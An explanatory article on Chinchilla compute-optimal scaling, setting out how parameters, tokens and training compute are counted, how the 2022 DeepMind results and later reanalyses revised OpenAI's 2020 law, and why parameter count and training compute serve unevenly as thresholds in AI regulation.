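# Chinchilla scaling and the choice between parameter count and training compute in AI governance

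## What do parameters, tokens and FLOP measure?

Chinchilla scaling is a rule of thumb for dividing a fixed amount of computation between the size of a language model and the amount of text it is trained on. Researchers at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published it in March 2022, along with Chinchilla, a model they had built to test it. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size of Gopher, the laboratory's earlier flagship, and took about as much computation to train, but it beat Gopher on nearly every test. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the large models of the day were too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

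The finding matters to governments because they have begun to write rules for the most capable AI models and need a way to identify them. Two simple measures are a model's size and the amount of computation used to train it. The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on computation, as did a 2023 US executive order that the next administration revoked. Chinchilla's challenge to size as a measure does not fully explain this choice, because researchers had proposed using computation in governance before 2022, and legislators continued to put model sizes into legal texts afterward.

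### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, using a very large set of stored numbers called parameters. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as a repeated process in which the developer feeds data through the model and the parameters change a little each time to improve the predictions. Training doesn't change the number of parameters, which is the model's size, or N. The developer fixes it before training starts, so a model with 175 billion parameters has that many even if nobody ever trains it.

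A token is a word or part of one, so English text has somewhat more tokens than words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of web pages whose 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens. The amount of training data, D, is the number of tokens the model processes during training, counting repeats. OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens. During training, it went through its copy of Wikipedia 3.4 times and through less than half of its much larger store of general web text, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020).

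Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. The model's loss is the average over many tokens, so lower is better. It cannot reach zero, because no model can be certain of every next word people write.

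### Counting the operations

Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Most are additions and multiplications of numbers with a decimal point, each called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Estimating C requires only the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D.

A layer of the model receives a list of numbers that represents a token and turns it into a new list, in which each entry is a weighted sum of the old entries. The weights are parameters, so for each token, each parameter requires one multiplication (weight times input) and one addition (into the running sum). The forward pass runs the input text through all the layers to produce a prediction, and it takes about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters.

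Training adds a backward pass, which finds out how to change each parameter so that the loss falls. Every layer needs two results here. One is how the loss responds to each of the layer's weights, because this is what adjusts them. The other is how the loss responds to each of the layer's inputs, because the layer before it needs this for its own weights. The chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, in the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, shows that each result takes a matrix multiplication with as many operations as the forward one. That makes 2N twice over, or 4N. Together with the forward pass, each token costs about 6N operations, and the whole training run costs

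C ≈ 6 × N × D.

For GPT-3, this is 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues got 3.14 × 10²³ because they used a slightly more precise parameter count, 174.6 billion.

The formula ignores the operations a model uses for attention, the step that compares each token with the others in the passage. Attention adds these operations without adding parameters. Brown and colleagues estimate that they are typically under 10% of the total. By the textbook's estimate, they outnumber the rest only when passages exceed roughly 64,000 tokens for a large model. The formula also ignores the step that updates the parameters. *Backward-forward FLOP ratio*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reports that the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass when developers process many examples at once, as they do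 with large models, but three times as many for small batches. Finally, the formula assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them, N has to be the number of parameters used per token.

None of this changes the estimate much. Hoffmann and colleagues counted every operation for six dense models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND. Published figures for a single model can differ more. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP. Its developers first published 5.76 × 10²³, and a later, more careful count by Hoffmann and colleagues gave 6.3 × 10²³. A difference of about a quarter hardly matters while, as Heim and Koessler note, the training compute of leading models grows about fourfold a year, but it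 could matter to a company whose model is close to a legal threshold.

Farhadi and Pratt (2026) were still teaching the rule of six at the University of Washington in March 2026, and it fits the European Commission's arithmetic. The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act include an example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion training tokens and training compute of 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. PPC Land reported the example in *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Multiplying the parameter count by the token count and then by six gives the same FLOP figure.

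The total can also be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the speed at which they actually ran and the time they ran. People most often go wrong here, because chip makers rate speed in FLOP per second, and "FLOPs" can mean either a number of operations or a number of operations per second. The two differ as distance differs from speed. Heim and Koessler's example is an Nvidia A100, a data-center chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that speed, GPT-3's training would have kept about 1,700 of these chips busy for a week. It would take longer in practice, since chips rarely sustain their rated speed. Lawyers also confuse the two quantities. The summary in Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models* defines training compute as a cumulative number of operations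 "per second".

There is still no agreed rule for which stages of training count toward a model's total compute. After the main training run, developers usually refine a model further, for instance by training it on examples of good answers. The AI Act's preamble includes the compute used in these later stages. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, partly because the formulas linking compute to performance are based on main runs alone.

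### What a scaling law predicts

Those formulas are scaling laws. A scaling law is a curve, fitted to the results of many training runs, that gives the loss to expect from a model of a certain size, a certain amount of data or a certain amount of compute. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models with anywhere from under a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss fell along a smooth power law in each quantity, as long as the others were not holding it back. For size, the fitted curve was

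L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.

Because the exponent is small, the loss falls slowly as parameters are added. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, a 5% reduction. The exponent for data was 0.095, so doubling the data lowers the loss by a little over 6%. The exponent for compute, spent on a model of the right size, was 0.05, so doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3%. On that curve, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

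Such small gains were worth pursuing because they were predictable. A developer can usually afford to train a very large model only once, and the curve lets it predict that model's performance from cheaper runs. Brown and colleagues tested this with GPT-3, extending the compute trend by two more orders of magnitude. They saw at most a slight departure from it.

The curve forecasts loss, though, while users care about what a model can do. Brown and colleagues found that lower loss brought gains across a broad range of language tasks, but the gains were uneven. GPT-3 still struggled with natural language inference, where the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, giving the model some worked examples first cut the accuracy of the smallest model in the GPT-3 family by almost 20% and raised that of the largest by 10%. A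 smooth loss curve doesn't show that reversal. Regulators are also concerned with the harm a model might cause, which is harder to infer from compute than its capabilities are. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale risks.

### Why models went by their size

Until 2022, people usually introduced language models by their parameter counts. Brown and colleagues traced the field's recent history through models with 100 million, 300 million, 1.5 billion, 8 billion, 11 billion and 17 billion parameters, up to their own with 175 billion. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), an account of a discussion among researchers about GPT-3, opens its section on scale by comparing that figure with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. It then gives amounts of text, measured in gigabytes.

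Describing models by size made sense because size is a single exact number that largely determines how much memory a model needs and how much it costs to run. At the time, it was also a fair guide to training compute. All eight GPT-3 models trained on 300 billion tokens, so the largest, with 1,400 times the parameters of the smallest, also took 1,400 times the compute. Other laboratories copied the token count, a practice Hoffmann and colleagues trace to GPT-3's example and to Kaplan and colleagues' advice to put most of any extra compute into size. The table below shows five of the largest dense models of the period, as listed in the Hoffmann paper. Its last two columns are calculated from the two before them.

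| Model (developer) | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | 6ND, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MT-NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |

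Excluding LaMDA, the largest of these models has three times as many parameters as the smallest, but all four were trained on nearly the same number of tokens. Ranking them by parameter count therefore gives the same order as ranking them by training compute.

LaMDA is the exception, and its token count is doubtful. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists it at 674 billion tokens, four times that count, and 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By those numbers LaMDA, the smallest of the five models, took more compute than GPT-3. Ranking models by compute requires their token counts, which even then were harder to establish than their parameter counts.

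Brown and colleagues had already noticed that models of very different sizes can take similar compute to train. RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens. The 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model was more than seven times as large but took roughly the same compute, because RoBERTa-Large trained on much more text. In 2020 this looked like a difference between older and newer training methods, and the press kept reporting parameter counts.

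### A number before the test

Testing is the surest way to learn what a model can do, but it requires a finished model, and some rules have to apply earlier. The US executive order, for example, required companies to notify the government of planned training runs as well as ongoing ones. The number of users, another possible sign of how much is at stake, is known only after the model is in use. Heim and Koessler favor training compute as a first filter partly because a developer can estimate it before training begins. The estimate is usually easy to make, since a laboratory planning a large run generally knows how many chips it will have and for how long.

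A parameter count is available just as early as training compute, because the developer has to choose it before the first training step. It is also easier to check afterwards, by counting the numbers in the finished model. The need for an early measure therefore rules out capability tests as the first filter, but it does not determine whether to use size or compute. That choice depends on which better predicts how good the finished model will be. The models published in 2020 and 2021 provided little evidence for separating the two, because nearly all developers trained on 300 billion tokens.

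## What did the Chinchilla experiments find?

Separating the effect of model size from the effect of training compute requires experiments that vary model size and training data independently. Kaplan and colleagues ran such experiments in 2020, and their results favored using extra compute mostly for larger models. By their fit, the best model size for training compute C grows as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model about 5 times larger and train it on about twice as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues, who set out to check this advice, gave the figures as 5.5 and 1.8.

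The advice rested on the 2020 experiments, in which a large model reached any given loss after far fewer tokens than a small one. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." Reaching a target loss with the least compute therefore meant training a model bigger than necessary and stopping while its loss was still about 10% above where it would have settled. Compared with training almost to the end, as most researchers did, this took 2.7 times as many parameters but 65% less compute.

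For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the formula from Kaplan and colleagues gives a model of about 485 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, or 0.4 tokens per parameter. MT-NLG was close to that in both size and ratio. Kaplan and colleagues warned that the trend could not last. Under their law, the amount of text grows so slowly with model size that, at roughly a trillion parameters, the predicted loss is lower than their own data curve allows for that much text. They thought this point was many orders of magnitude away, and their estimate of it was uncertain by a factor of ten either way. Two years later, MT-NLG was within a factor of two of that size.

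### Two objections to the 2020 experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues objected to how Kaplan and colleagues had set the learning rate, which controls how far each parameter moves in one training step. Developers usually raise the rate during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually, and the loss improves as the rate comes down. Kaplan and colleagues gave nearly every model the same schedule of 250,000 steps, or about 131 billion tokens. They estimated how a model would do with less text from its loss partway through the run, when the learning rate was still high. A run planned for the shorter length would have ended with a lower loss.

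On this account, short training looked worse than it was, which made small models trained on a lot of text look better at small compute budgets. Since the best amount of text already looked large at small budgets, there seemed little need to increase it at bigger ones, and nearly all the extra compute seemed better used on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a schedule more than 25% too long clearly raised the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had also tried several schedules and judged the choice "mostly irrelevant", but they tested them on a model with only 3 million parameters.

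Hoffmann and colleagues also objected to the small size of the 2020 models. Many of those models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann and colleagues' models had more than 500 million and the largest had 16 billion. They saw a slight bend in the relationship between compute and the best achievable loss, so a line fitted to very small models gave a different optimum from a line fitted to larger ones. Later researchers agreed that the small scale had distorted the 2020 result, but they did not agree about the learning-rate schedule.

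### Three estimates of the best size

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, each on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the compute-optimal model size, which is the size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute.

The training-curve method used models of up to about 10 billion parameters. The team trained each size four times, with the longest schedule 16 times the length of the shortest, and plotted each run's loss against the compute it had used so far. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they recorded the size and token count of the run with the lowest loss. Each selected run was in the last 15% of its training, which supports the view that the learning-rate schedule should end when training does. The best model size and token count both grew as C^0.50, where C is training compute.

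In the fixed-budget method, the team chose nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each, giving every model as many tokens as the budget allowed. A model of twice the size therefore got half the text. At each budget, loss was lowest at one model size and higher for smaller and larger models. The best size grew in proportion to C^0.49, where C is the compute budget. When the team repeated the method on two other datasets, the exponent was 0.50 for web pages and 0.53 for computer code.

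The last method fitted a formula to the final losses of all these runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor. A/N^α is a penalty for limited model size, which shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is a penalty for limited training text, which shrinks as the token count grows. The other letters are constants chosen to make the formula match the measured losses as closely as possible.

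| Estimate | Exponent for size | Exponent for tokens | Size with 10 times the compute | Tokens with 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | × 3.2 | × 3.2 |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | × 3.1 | × 3.2 |
| Fitted formula, as published in 2022 | 0.46 | 0.54 | × 2.9 | × 3.5 |
| OpenAI's 2020 law | 0.73 | 0.27 | × 5.4 | × 1.9 |

The team also tested the 2020 law directly against the training-curve method. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the optimal size is about 4.7 billion parameters under the 2020 law and about 2.9 billion under the training-curve method. They trained a model close to each size, with the same batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width, and the smaller model had the lower final loss.

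### Why size and text grow together

The exponents follow from minimizing the formula at a fixed budget. Because C = 6ND, choosing N also settles D, which has to be C/(6N). Substituting this gives the loss as a function of size alone:

L(N) = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6N/C)^β.

As N rises, the size penalty falls and the text penalty grows. The lowest loss is where the two changes cancel, which is where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

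−αA × N^(−α−1) + βB × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0.

Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

In words, the best model is the one for which 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more text. Solving for the two quantities gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, the best model size and amount of training text both grow as the square root of compute, so the number of tokens per parameter stays the same at every budget. If β is smaller than α, the text penalty shrinks more slowly than the size penalty, so the best number of tokens per parameter rises with the budget. For the formula to give the 2020 exponent of 0.73 for model size, β would have to be 2.7 times α.

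The constants A and B, along with the exponents, determine the ratio of training tokens to parameters. By the training-curve method, a compute-optimal model with 1 billion parameters needs 20.2 billion tokens, one with 10 billion needs 205 billion, and one with a trillion needs 21.2 trillion. These estimates are the source of the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. By the same estimates, a model the size of GPT-3 should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, about 12 times as many as GPT-3 was, and one the size of Gopher on 5.9 trillion, about 20 times as many as Gopher was. Researchers now call models like these undertrained.

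### The test against Gopher

The three methods gave a best size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the top of that range and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla has 80 layers, as Gopher does, but they are half as wide. Most of a layer's parameters are in tables whose sides are both proportional to its width, so halving the width leaves about a quarter of the parameters.

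The main comparison used MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. Chinchilla got 67.6% right, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Forecasters had expected the best score to be only 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. It scored between 32% and 39% in those four, so neither model did well in them.

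On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests contributed by many researchers, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%, though Gopher scored higher on four of them. The gap was similar on a reading test drawn from high-school exams, 82.3% against 71.6%. It was much smaller on some tests of common sense, and both models scored 81.8% on PIQA, which asks about everyday physical situations. Chinchilla also beat MT-NLG, which has more than seven times as many parameters and took more compute to train, on four of the five tests for which the paper gives comparable scores.

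Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and used the same compute, but the two models also differed in other ways. Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two comparable models at this scale, with none in between, and they trained Chinchilla just once. They also improved the training recipe by using a newer optimizer, the rule that turns each computed correction into a change in the parameters, and by keeping a more precise copy of the parameters while updating them. In a trial on a 680-million-parameter model, the new recipe clearly beat Gopher's. Chinchilla also split text into tokens slightly differently, which its developers thought helped with mathematics and chemistry. Some of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher therefore came from better training rather than from the ratio of text to size, but nobody trained a 280-billion-parameter model with the new recipe to measure how much.

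Hoffmann and colleagues also raised the possibility of test leakage, since Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text as Gopher and so had more chances to have seen the test passages before. They thought this might inflate its scores on tests of how well a model predicts a piece of text, where it beat Gopher on every collection they tried. They therefore gave more weight to MMLU and BIG-bench, where they thought leakage was less of a concern. On the other hand, they fitted a single power law to all the budgets, and the bend they saw at large budgets suggests that the best model may be even smaller than that fit indicates.

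The controlled experiments on smaller models provide stronger evidence for the ratio than Chinchilla does. Training Chinchilla showed that the prediction still worked at a compute budget about 200 times larger than the largest in the fixed-budget experiments.

### A mistake in the fitted formula

The fitted formula gave a different result from the other two methods. At Gopher's budget, it put the optimal model size at 40 billion parameters, or about 60 tokens per parameter, and this ratio rose with the budget. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to find out why in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original results, so they recovered them from a chart in the 2022 paper. Each dot's position gave the size and compute of a training run, and its color gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs, left out five with extremely high losses, and fitted the same formula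 to the other 240.

| | Published in 2022 | Refitted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent for size, β/(α+β) | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Tokens per parameter at the optimum | about 70 | about 20 |

The refitted formula agrees with the training-curve and fixed-budget methods, and with the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues actually used for Chinchilla. The original error arose in the fitting software, which adjusts the constants step by step and stops when further steps bring almost no improvement. The 2022 team averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made each improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped too soon. One of the 2022 team's lead authors confirmed this after Besiroglu and colleagues published their first version. The published 2022 paper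 added to the error by rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself inflates the text penalty by about 13% for a typical run.

The 2022 paper gave a suspiciously narrow range for the size exponent in the formula, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, and the Chinchilla team had probably done fewer than 500.

The table applies the formula, with corrected constants, to Gopher, Chinchilla and the 40-billion-parameter model that the faulty version favored, to show what was wrong with Gopher's design. All three models take roughly the same compute.

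| Model | Tokens per parameter | Size penalty | Text penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) | 1.1 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion, 1.4 trillion) | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Faulty formula's choice (40 billion, 2.4 trillion) | 60 | 0.099 | 0.062 | 1.978 |

Gopher's extra parameters lowered its predicted loss by 0.031, but its shortage of text raised it by 0.057. A compute-optimal model would have reached Gopher's predicted loss with about half of Gopher's compute. The table also shows that predicted loss changes little near the optimum. Tripling the number of tokens per parameter, from 20 to 60, raises it by only 0.2%, which is part of the reason developers can over-train small models. Kaplan and colleagues had likewise calculated in 2020 that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most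 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

These predictions extrapolate from a formula fitted to models of up to 16 billion parameters. The formula's constants are also uncertain, especially B, which is estimated at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs that had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and losses up to 70% higher than other runs with similar compute. They could not explain the high losses, and the formula fits such runs badly, so it may predict poorly for models even more undertrained than Gopher.

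### Why the 2020 law came out differently

Two papers from June 2024 looked for the source of the disagreement between OpenAI's law and DeepMind's. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, copied OpenAI's 2020 setup as closely as they could, then changed one thing at a time and measured the effect on the exponent for model size. They analyzed more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text. The copied setup gave exponents of 0.86 and 0.84 on the two collections. These should be compared with 0.88, the figure in Kaplan and colleagues' raw data before they corrected for batch size and got 0.73.

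Their first change was to count the operations in the model's last layer, which the 2020 team had left out. That layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for each possible token. Its size depends on the vocabulary, so it is a small part of a large model and most of a tiny one. Leaving it out understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Counting it brought the exponent down to 0.70.

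The next change was to the warm-up, which in 2020 had lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, whatever its size. Small models on small compute budgets should have finished training before the warm-up ended, so they had to train longer to do well. This inflated the best token count for small budgets. Making the warm-up proportional to model size lowered the exponent to 0.60.

Lowering the learning rate until the end of each run, the remedy Hoffmann and colleagues had in mind, moved the exponent only to 0.57. Choosing the batch size and learning rate separately for each model accounted for the rest of the difference. The 2020 team had processed half a million tokens between updates, so their smallest models got only a few hundred updates. After this change, the exponents were 0.52 and 0.50, even with a learning rate that stayed constant after the warm-up. Letting the rate fall lowered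 the finished models' loss but had little effect on which size was best.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion almost entirely by calculation. Kaplan and colleagues had left embeddings, the table that converts each token into a list of numbers, out of a model's size because their trends looked cleaner that way, while Hoffmann and colleagues had included them. Embeddings make up half the parameters in a model with about 10 million others but hardly matter in a model with billions. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to calculate losses for models as small as those of 2020, and counted the models' sizes without embeddings. The best size appeared to grow as C^0.74 with the 2022 constants and C^0.78 with the corrected ones, close to the 0.73 that OpenAI had reported.

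As a check, they then trained five tiny models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all the parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. Switching from the 2020 learning-rate schedule to the 2022 one raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation predicts a decrease.

Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to the parameters that Kaplan and colleagues left out, while Porian and colleagues find that the warm-up and the batch size mattered about as much. The second account is based on many more and larger runs. Both teams arrive at an exponent near 0.5, and both find that Hoffmann and colleagues were right about the exponent but mostly wrong about why the earlier one differed. The 2020 law was accurate for very small models under one way of counting parameters, but developers had extended it to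 models hundreds of times larger.

### How firm is the figure of 20?

The sizes of the models in the 2022 experiments are uncertain. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated them from the layer counts and widths listed in the 2022 paper. The sizes from a standard formula differed from the published ones for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and up to 15.2%. Schaeffer and colleagues then refitted the loss formula with the published sizes, the standard ones and a third set closer to the published figures. In each case the optimum stayed near 20 tokens per parameter, falling by 0.6 to 1.2 for every tenfold increase in compute, which is within the uncertainty.

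Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the models' parameter counts to test the result. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the ratio of tokens to parameters but kept it constant across compute budgets. Adding the same number of parameters to every model, or exaggerating the differences between small and large models, made the ratio rise or fall with compute. Leaving out embeddings is roughly an additive error, which fits the explanation of the 2020 result. They conclude that developers can still rely on the Chinchilla rule, but their study reanalyzes the old experiments, so it cannot show whether the rule holds for newer models and data.

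Newer experiments find faults in the formula. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a formula that combines features of the 2020 and 2022 laws. On one large set of training runs, the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variation in loss and the new one explained 99.8%. The Chinchilla formula's prediction errors were about twice as large for models within the size range of the fitted data (0.77 against 0.41) and three times as large for models above that range (1.48 against 0.47), though the two formulas were nearly equal on the most distant predictions. With a more limited selection of the same runs, the Chinchilla formula did much worse at long range, with an error of 9.82 against 1.57. A formula can therefore fit existing data almost perfectly and still be unreliable for the much larger models that developers want to plan.

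The quality of the text affects the ratio more directly. Researchers at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek found that size and tokens should grow roughly in proportion, as Besiroglu and colleagues report, but that better data requires fewer tokens per parameter. The loss formula suggests that this is because the text penalty shrinks when each token teaches the model more, so more of the compute budget should go to size. With the corrected constants, the ratio is about 18 at Gopher's budget, and it would fall to about 14 if cleaner text reduced B by just 10% and changed nothing else. Porian and colleagues found ratios of 14 to 16 on one of their collections of web text and 11 to 22 on the other.

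## Why does the result make parameter count a poor sign of capability?

The Chinchilla formula has one penalty for limited size and another for limited training text. A larger model should predict text better than a smaller one if it trains on at least as much text. If it trains on less, either model can do better, depending on which penalty differs more between them. Parameter count therefore ranks models reliably only when the larger ones train on at least as much text. Until 2022 they roughly did, because nearly every developer of a large model used about 300 billion tokens, whatever the model's size.

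### The largest dense model against Chinchilla

Megatron-Turing NLG (MT-NLG) has 7.6 times as many parameters as Chinchilla but trained on about a fifth as much text, 270 billion tokens against 1.4 trillion. With the corrected constants, MT-NLG's extra parameters lower its predicted loss by 0.041 relative to Chinchilla's, but its smaller amount of training text raises it by 0.062, so Chinchilla should have the lower loss. To match Chinchilla's predicted loss, MT-NLG would have needed about 420 billion tokens and 2.3 times Chinchilla's training compute.

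Hoffmann and colleagues report scores that can be compared across four models on five tests. In LAMBADA, a model must predict the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag it must choose the most plausible continuation of a description. PIQA covers everyday physical tasks, Winogrande tests whether a model can tell which person or thing a sentence refers to, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a text. The columns are ordered from the smallest model to the largest, and the last row gives simple means.

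| Test | Chinchilla (70 billion) | GPT-3 (175 billion) | Gopher (280 billion) | MT-NLG (530 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 77.4% | 76.2% | 74.5% | 76.6% |
| HellaSwag | 80.8% | 78.9% | 79.2% | 80.2% |
| PIQA | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| Winogrande | 74.9% | 70.2% | 70.1% | 73.0% |
| BoolQ | 83.7% | 60.5% | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| Average | 79.7% | 73.4% | 77.0% | 78.0% |

Among the three models trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, the average score rises with size. Chinchilla, the smallest of the four, has the highest average. MT-NLG beats it only on PIQA, by 0.2 points.

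Three of Chinchilla's four leads over MT-NLG are under two points, though. The two models also came from different laboratories, which used different training text and sometimes different prompts. MT-NLG scored only 47.9% on the high-school reading test, against Chinchilla's 82.3%, but Hoffmann and colleagues warn that the prompts differed too much for a fair comparison. MT-NLG's 460 billion additional parameters still gave it no overall advantage, so parameter count is an unreliable way to rank the two, even though the scores don't show that Chinchilla is far better.

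Even among models trained on the same number of tokens, size predicted performance less well than the averages suggest. Without BoolQ, on which GPT-3 did badly, GPT-3 averages 76.6% and Gopher 76.4%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, GPT-3 scored 71.2% and Gopher 61.3% when each prompt included 64 worked examples. Gopher has 100 billion more parameters than Jurassic-1, but the two were about equally good at predicting the texts in The Pile, a collection that ranges from medical abstracts to film subtitles. Of the 16 parts with figures for both models, Gopher did better on eight, Jurassic-1 on seven, and they tied on one. Each laboratory chose its own mix of training text, and such differences can outweigh a 60% difference in size.

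### Equal compute, unequal models

Training compute didn't reliably track capability in these comparisons either, although people often take the lesson of Chinchilla to be that compute matters and size doesn't. Gopher and Chinchilla used the same compute, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. By the 6ND formula, MT-NLG used 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1.5 times Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³, but performed slightly worse.

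Compute does limit how good a model can be. For any budget there is a best division between size and text, and putting that division back into the loss formula gives the lowest loss the budget can buy:

L*(C) = E + K × C^(−αβ/(α+β)),

where K is a constant that depends on A, B, α and β. With the corrected values, the exponent is −0.178. The part above E is the avoidable loss. Ten times the compute, well spent, reduces the avoidable loss by about a third.

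Size also sets a limit, because a model's loss can't fall below E + A/N^α however much text it trains on. The table compares the two limits with the loss the formula predicts for each model.

| Model | Lowest loss at its size, with unlimited text | Lowest loss with its compute, well divided | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-NLG | 1.858 | 1.964 | 1.995 |
| Gopher | 1.868 | 1.978 | 2.000 |
| GPT-3 | 1.876 | 1.992 | 2.009 |
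| Chinchilla | 1.899 | 1.974 | 1.974 |

For the three undertrained models, the predicted loss is more than 0.13 above the limit set by parameter count, a gap several times the spread in predicted loss among all four models. That limit also ranks Chinchilla last. The limit set by training compute is much closer, at most 0.031 below the predicted loss, but it still ranks MT-NLG ahead of Chinchilla because MT-NLG's developers could have trained a better model with the compute they used.

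These figures are extrapolations, like the earlier predictions for Gopher. The figure for MT-NLG is particularly doubtful because the model was trained on only 0.5 tokens per parameter, close to the region where the formula fits badly. Its real loss may have been higher than the value in the table.

Training compute limits how low a model's loss can go, but a large compute budget does not guarantee a low loss. If a developer used Chinchilla's entire budget on a model with 1 billion parameters, the predicted loss would be 2.19, and a run with a better balance of parameters and training data could reach that loss with less than a hundredth of the compute. The limit also depends on the methods of the time, because better text or a better model design changes the constants in the scaling law and gives a lower loss for the same compute.

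### Ranking, bounding and screening

A proxy for capability can be used to rank models, set an upper bound on what a model could do, or identify models that should be examined more closely. The Chinchilla result affects each of these uses differently.

Ranking is the most demanding use of a proxy, because the proxy has to put any two models in the right order. Neither parameter count nor training compute can do this, but the errors are smaller with compute. Of the large dense models of its time, MT-NLG had the most lopsided division of compute between parameters and training data. By the corrected formula, a compute-optimal model could have matched its predicted loss with about 51 billion parameters, a tenth of its size, and about a third of its compute. So among models built with similar methods, a threefold difference in compute was probably enough to outweigh a poor division of the budget.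 Even a fourfold difference in size was not always enough, since Gopher was four times as large as Chinchilla and performed worse.

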